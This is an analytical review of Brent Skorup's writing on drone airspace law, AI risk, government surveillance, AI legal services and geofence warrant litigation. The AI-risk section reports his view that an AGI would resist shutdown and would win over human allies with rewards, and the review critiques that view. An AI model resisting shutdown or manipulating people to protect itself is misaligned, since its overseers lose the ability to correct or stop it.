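The last edition, *Is Your State Ready for Drone Commerce?* (2023), scores states on six factors worth a total of 100 points. Arkansas came first with 90 points, and Texas tied for 14th with 54.

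| Factor | Maximum | What earns full points | Arkansas | Texas |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Airspace lease law | 30 | Authorities may lease the air above both state and local roads | 30 | 30 |
| Avigation easement law | 25 | Aircraft may cross private land if they don't endanger people or disturb its use | 25 | 0 |
| Task force or programme office | 20 | The state has an active body for commercial drones | 20 | 20 |
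| Air rights law | 10 | Landowners own the air above their land, subject to a right of flight | 10 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 10 | The state helps run a test area open to drone companies | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs estimate | 5 | The state is in the top fifth for drone job advertisements per resident | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **90** | **54** |

States can also earn partial points. A law that covers only state roads or only local roads is worth 10 points, as is a task force that has lapsed. Oklahoma came second with 74 points and North Dakota third with 70. Mississippi, Nebraska and Rhode Island tied for last with one point each, for job advertisements.

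Arkansas gained 20 points between 2022 and 2023, moving from joint second to first. The points appear to be for its task force or programme office. However, the report's list of 19 states with such a body leaves out Arkansas, while its table of scores gives 23 states, including Arkansas, full points for having one. Skorup probably updated the table but forgot the list. Without those 20 points, Arkansas would have finished behind Oklahoma.

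The scorecard mostly measures whether a state has the laws that Skorup recommends. Three kinds of property law account for 65 of the 100 points, and two of the three come from a 1922 model law. Colorado and Wyoming each scored 38 points, 35 of them for adopting the model law's provisions.

The scores don't count flights, accidents or money invested. North Dakota approved $28 million for a statewide drone traffic system in 2019, but no factor measures such spending. Texas tied for 14th, although the Dallas area has become one of the country's busiest markets for drone delivery. Skorup acknowledges "some subjectivity" in the weights and does not test whether states with higher scores attract more drone services.

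The ranking is better understood as a way to persuade lawmakers. Skorup said its purpose was to interest state and local aviation leaders in drones (Moore, 2023, *Arkansas and Oklahoma top the drone commerce readiness rankings*). He made his case to similar audiences on podcasts. In Across the States' *Drones and Federalism w/Brent Skorup* (2021), he discussed state and local drone management with an official of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators. In MarketScale's *Which States Are Embracing Drones*, he discussed the rankings with an aviation lawyer.

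### Federal and state authority in 2026

The FAA has long warned that local restrictions could become a "patchwork quilt" that makes air traffic harder to manage (DRONELIFE, 2023). At least 44 states had drone laws by 2023, according to Jones Day's *FAA Updates Its Stance on Preemption of State and Local Drone Laws* (2023).

Skorup replies that Congress never took low-altitude airspace away from the states. When it declared "complete sovereignty" over American airspace in 1926, it meant sovereignty against other countries, and the same law let states reserve airspace for themselves. Congress dropped that provision in 1958, which counts against his argument, but he answers that nobody in Congress discussed ending the states' power and that the new law preserved existing legal remedies.

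A bigger difficulty is a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a night-time curfew on jets in Burbank, California. Skorup expects states and cities to set time-of-day rules for drones, so he would have to persuade courts that drones near the ground are different from jets taking off at an airport.

The FAA's position softened in 2023. In April, it acknowledged in its manual for pilots that some state and local authorities "may also restrict access to local airspace". Skorup concluded that federal law does not occupy the whole field of low-altitude restrictions. In July, the FAA recognised some state laws in a new fact sheet, which he welcomed in *Good FAA Update on State and Local Rules for Drone Airspace*. But the agency still claimed exclusive federal authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. A state could protect privacy under the fact sheet but might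 well face a challenge if it laid out a network of drone routes.

In 2017 a federal court struck down a rule in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned drones below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission. But in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld Texas's ban on low drone flights over prisons, other sensitive sites and large sports venues. The cases suggest that a state can ban drones over particular places more easily than a city can ban them from nearly all its low-altitude airspace.

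Drone rules have continued to multiply and vary from place to place. DRONELIFE's *FAA preemption* reports new restrictions in California, Arizona and Alabama, and operators' worries about the differences between them. Skorup could fairly argue that a clear division of powers would help, but his plan would also let states and cities decide more.

Federal policy has moved towards shared airspace. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, under which approved data services would help drones at or below 400 feet avoid one another. The U.S. Department of Transportation followed in December with its *Advanced Air Mobility National Strategy* (2025), in which it expected the first air taxi operations by 2027. According to Nilsson (2026), in *AAM National Strategy*, the department envisages "cooperative areas" where several service providers work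 under FAA rules. This arrangement is much closer to the system Dourado defended than to exclusive corridors.

Air taxis have also taken longer than companies hoped. When Skorup wrote in 2019, some companies were aiming to test commercial service by 2023. Reason's *We Could Have Flying Cars by 2028* (March 2026) still expressed only "cautious optimism". The delay leaves time to try auctions before anyone has a valuable route to defend. It also means that Skorup's predictions of congestion and squatting remain untested.

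### Automated road vehicles

Skorup has written much less about cars. His main contribution is a 2017 comment on a federal proposal to require new cars to have radios that report their position and speed to nearby vehicles. He cites the comment in *Auctioning Airspace* as part of his case against mandatory common technology. He says the radio standard had not been widely adopted despite two decades of government support.

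The government never adopted the requirement, and in 2020 the FCC gave more than half of the spectrum reserved for such radios to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. That outcome fits Skorup's warning about officials choosing a technology too early. Supporters of the mandate could reply that slow adoption was the reason for a mandate, since a radio that communicates with other cars is of little use until many cars have one.

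Skorup was optimistic about self-driving cars in the discussion with Dourado. He expected them to become much safer than human drivers one day, and he had found regulators "fairly accommodating" because many of them accepted that argument.

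## Artificial intelligence, surveillance and free speech

Skorup published several pieces on AI in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT made it a political subject. Some appeared in a newsletter associated with the Mercatus Center's AI and Progress Project, whose stated aim, according to Sidestack's *Digital Spirits*, was "a Liberal framework to guide AI policy". These newsletter pieces include "AI Alignment and Future Threats", which also ran in the online magazine *Discourse*, and "The Emerging Global Divide Over AI Regulation".

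### Domestication or extinction

In *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, a 2023 essay for the Mercatus Center's *Discourse*, Skorup warned that people could come to depend on AI and submit to it. He calls this "human domestication" and compares it to the way humans turned wolves into companions. He thinks it is much more likely than a very capable system killing everyone, which some AI safety researchers fear and which some cite in wanting to pause development.

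He expects an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, plan and communicate much as people do, to resist being shut down. But he argues that an AGI clever enough to want to survive would see that it needs people to pay its server bills, repair fibre-optic cables chewed by squirrels and replace broken cooling fans. Trying to exterminate people would also provoke sabotage and guerrilla war. In his view, the AGI would do better to reward human allies, who would defend it as long as the damage fell on others.

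This reasoning works only while machines need human maintenance. Skorup expects robots to work in warehouses and as fry cooks, and robots that could also replace a cooling fan would remove one of his main reasons for thinking that an AGI would keep people alive. He also assumes that the system plans sensibly for its own future, but a system with a badly chosen goal could do enormous damage without doing so. Many safety researchers would regard losing the ability to switch AI off as a catastrophe in itself.

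His near-term predictions are easier to believe. Companies and agencies would combine data on people's purchases, travel, social media posts and web histories, then use it to set individual prices and decide whom to serve. Most people would enjoy robotaxis and better-matched schools and loans. A minority, including felons, dissidents and their families, would end up on "no-ride lists and no-bank lists".

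Skorup compares AI with the car to show that societies tolerate dangerous technology once enough people depend on it. He writes that motor vehicles have killed "hundreds of millions of people in the past century", which is far too high. Road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year, and even a century at that rate would total 120 million. The comparison still works with the smaller number.

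Skorup also opposes an AI pause, arguing that it would stop only commercial and consumer services while armies and intelligence agencies carried on. As an example, he notes that by 2023 the US military had been flying drones weighing over three tons for 20 years, while Walmart still needed two licensed operators for each drone delivery and could fly only a mile in Florida. This is a reasonable objection to a pause on commercial AI alone, but a much weaker one to narrower rules, such as safety tests before a model's release.

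### Advice to state task forces

By October 2023, several states had set up bodies to list the AI systems their agencies used and to recommend policies. In *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties*, Skorup (2023) suggested four subjects for these bodies, mostly about how governments use AI.

Skorup first addressed video surveillance. Police were using AI to search records of hundreds of millions of car trips for likely drug traffickers, and were obtaining footage from doorbell cameras and driverless cars. He wanted states to generally require "a warrant or court order" before an agency acquires privately held video. A search warrant requires probable cause, but some court orders require less. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that such an order was not enough to obtain a suspect's phone location records. Skorup also sees "nothing objectionable" in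 businesses helping the police, so it is unclear whether his proposal would let a shopkeeper volunteer a recording of a theft without a judge's approval.

Cities including Atlanta and Houston had required some businesses to install surveillance cameras and give police access to the recordings. Skorup next argued that these rules probably violate the constitutional ban on taking private property without compensation. He relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a case about a New York law that made landlords let cable companies attach equipment to their buildings, usually for a single payment of $1. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however little space it uses.

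The precedent only partly applies. Teleprompter owned the cables and boxes on Jean Loretto's building, whereas a shop that buys a camera to comply with a city rule owns it. The Court itself drew this distinction, saying that states could still require landlords to provide smoke detectors and mailboxes, and that a law requiring landlords to supply the cable equipment might be a different case because they would then own it. *Loretto* would fit much better if the city or its contractor owned the camera. Even then, the usual remedy for a taking is payment, so a city willing to pay could keep its cameras. Skorup wants states to prevent such mandates altogether.

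The Fourth Amendment gives him a stronger argument against compulsory police access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A shop that must hand over its recordings could make the same argument.

Skorup also worried that banks were using AI to decide which customers to drop ("debanking") and that officials could use AI-assisted audits against political opponents. His recommendation here was vaguer, asking the task forces only for policies that "promote fairness". The task forces could have started by comparing audit rates between groups, as researchers from Stanford, the Treasury and elsewhere had done in January 2023. That study estimated that the federal tax agency audited Black taxpayers at roughly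 three to five times the rate of other taxpayers.

The last subject was commercially available information, personal data that companies sell to anyone, including government agencies. It includes employment histories, social media posts and location records. According to a declassified report to the Director of National Intelligence, agencies were acquiring more of this data without warrants. Skorup wanted an elected official, such as the state attorney general, to approve its use "at the very least". But attorneys general often oversee prosecutions, so they are hardly neutral judges of whether the state should have the evidence. Under his minimum standard, a doorbell recording would also get more protection than years of purchased location data, which could reveal far more about someone's life.

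### Rules for developers

None of these recommendations would require an AI company to test a model or disclose how it works. People who favour binding rules for developers argue that limits on government users come too late. An agency that buys a system to select tax audits may be unable to examine the data used to build it, and the developer will already have made the choices that could bias the results.

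The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also objects to how opponents of regulation frame the debate. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* rejects the portrayal of regulation as "anti-innovation" and of AI's current course as inevitable. Skorup comes close to the second idea when he writes that lawmakers will eventually be unable to "kill AI" because it will be too decentralised and have too many defenders.

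In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI models. Skorup discussed their legislation in a radio interview listed by the Mercatus Center. Congress did not adopt the plan, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In his *Discourse* essay, Skorup warns regulators against cutting down the "tall poppies", the few leading companies that he thinks produce most economic progress. A licence requirement could indeed delay many harmless uses to prevent a few dangerous ones. But the future he describes in the same essay is a problem for his approach, because much of the exclusion from services would come from banks, airlines and taxi companies, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private companies. He ends by asking who can be cut off from essential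 services and who decides, without proposing a rule.

### AI and access to legal help

In 2024 Skorup and the constitutional lawyer Anastasia Boden wrote "Welcoming Our AI Overlords and Improving Americans' Access to Justice". Americans often can't afford a lawyer for a civil case such as an eviction or a debt claim. Arbel (2025) cites an estimate that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved each year, but warns that such figures are "notoriously unreliable". Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, reports that federally funded legal aid groups turn away at least half of requests, and more than 60% in Boston.

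States generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. Anyone may publish general legal information, but a non-lawyer who advises someone on a particular case may be breaking the law. A chatbot would probably be allowed to explain what an eviction notice is, but telling a tenant which defence to raise is much closer to practising law. Some reformers would narrow the definition of legal practice. Others would let approved services operate under supervision, as Utah began doing in 2020.

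The restrictions also raise a free-speech question, since legal advice consists of words. The non-profit Upsolve challenged New York's rules because it wanted trained volunteers to advise people sued over debts. A federal judge ruled for Upsolve in 2022, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in September 2025, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test to the rules. The case concerned human volunteers, but the decision probably also makes it harder for an AI company to claim a constitutional right to give legal advice.

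The obvious danger is bad advice that sounds convincing. In a 2025 study, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of test questions. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, but the tools were meant for lawyers, who can check an answer more easily than a tenant can. The researcher Damien Charlotin's list of court cases involving material invented by AI, such as fictitious precedents, passed 1,000 cases in 2026. Many involved people without a lawyer. The list can't show how often AI gets the law wrong, because judges have little reason to mention AI help that was accurate.

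Companies may also exaggerate. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its advertising of a "robot lawyer". The agency said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

The law professor David Engstrom sees "massive access-widening potential" in AI but warns that errors and bias disproportionately affect low-income Americans, according to Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*. He recommends tools that don't depend on complex legal reasoning. For example, a service that finds the right form and filing deadline could help someone who would otherwise lose by default. Letting AI choose a legal strategy is harder to justify because bad advice could persuade someone to abandon a good claim.

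Even accurate tools could cause trouble if they made lawsuits much cheaper to file. Arbel considers several ways courts could cope, including higher fees, stricter standards for complaints and much more funding.

### Geofence warrants

At Cato, Skorup has taken his concern about surveillance to court. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether police violated the Fourth Amendment by using a "geofence" warrant, which orders a technology company to identify phones that were near a crime.

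Police in Virginia had no suspect for a 2019 credit union robbery, so they obtained a warrant for records from Google's Location History service. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. Finally, they asked for the identities of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. They did not go back to a magistrate between steps.

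A trial judge thought the warrant was defective but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. An appeals panel then held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily given his data to Google. The full appeals court split 7–7 on whether a search had occurred.

Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, asked the justices to start from what "search" ordinarily meant when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, which they read as any investigative act meant to reveal private information. Courts usually ask instead whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, a test Cato's lawyers consider too abstract. They also argued that the police had conducted three separate searches, each of which needed a magistrate's approval.

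Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. Cavedon and his co-authors' most distinctive argument was that people still own property they store with someone else. In 1878 the Supreme Court held that sealed letters keep their protection while in the mail. Google let users copy and delete their location records and restrict how they were used, and more than half the states define digital data as property. Skorup also relies on property rights to defend landowners against low-flying drones.

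Those state laws are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many define "property" to punish theft or computer crime. They show that data can belong to somebody, but not that it belongs to the user rather than Google. Google's contract is better evidence, but Google can rewrite it, and the constitutional protection might then shrink. Cavedon and colleagues first write that Chatrie "may own" his records, then drop the qualification in their conclusion.

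On the day of the oral argument, Skorup said that "warrantless digital dragnets have no place in a free society", according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Scholar* (2026). The police had a warrant in this case, but would not have needed one under the appeals panel's reasoning. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026) instead urged the justices to avoid an all-or-nothing ruling and to encourage legislation.

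In *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on privacy and extended *Carpenter*. Google's Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres and recorded its position 720 times a day on average, compared with 101 for the phone-company records in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan rejected both arguments and noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it.

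Chatrie therefore won on the main question, but the majority did not adopt Cato's definition of a search or its property theory. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch, who concurred separately, would have decided the case on property grounds, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of the three steps, and that court could still conclude that a single, sufficiently detailed warrant covered them all.

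The ruling may have little effect on Google, which moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The decision matters more for companies that still hold their customers' location records.

### Cameras and purchased data

Two months before the *Chatrie* ruling, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank, 2026) supported two people suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its network of more than 170 automatic licence-plate cameras. A federal judge had ruled for the city, and the plaintiffs appealed to the court that had split evenly over Chatrie's records.

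One of them, Lee Schmidt, learned during the lawsuit that the cameras had recorded his car 526 times in about four and a half months, roughly four times a day. That is far less than Location History recorded, and licence plates are visible to anyone on the road. The property argument from *Chatrie* would not help the drivers much either, since they don't own the city's photographs. But the Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information the police obtain. The same appeals court also ruled in 2021 against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city.

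Since July 2025, Virginia law has generally required police to delete licence-plate records after 21 days, and more than a dozen states have laws restricting police use of facial recognition. No general federal statute governs how police use AI.

After *Chatrie*, police generally need a warrant to demand phone location records from a company, but the Court did not decide whether they need one to buy such data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to adopt a similar restriction. Its law goes further than the minimum Skorup had proposed in 2023, which was approval by an elected official.
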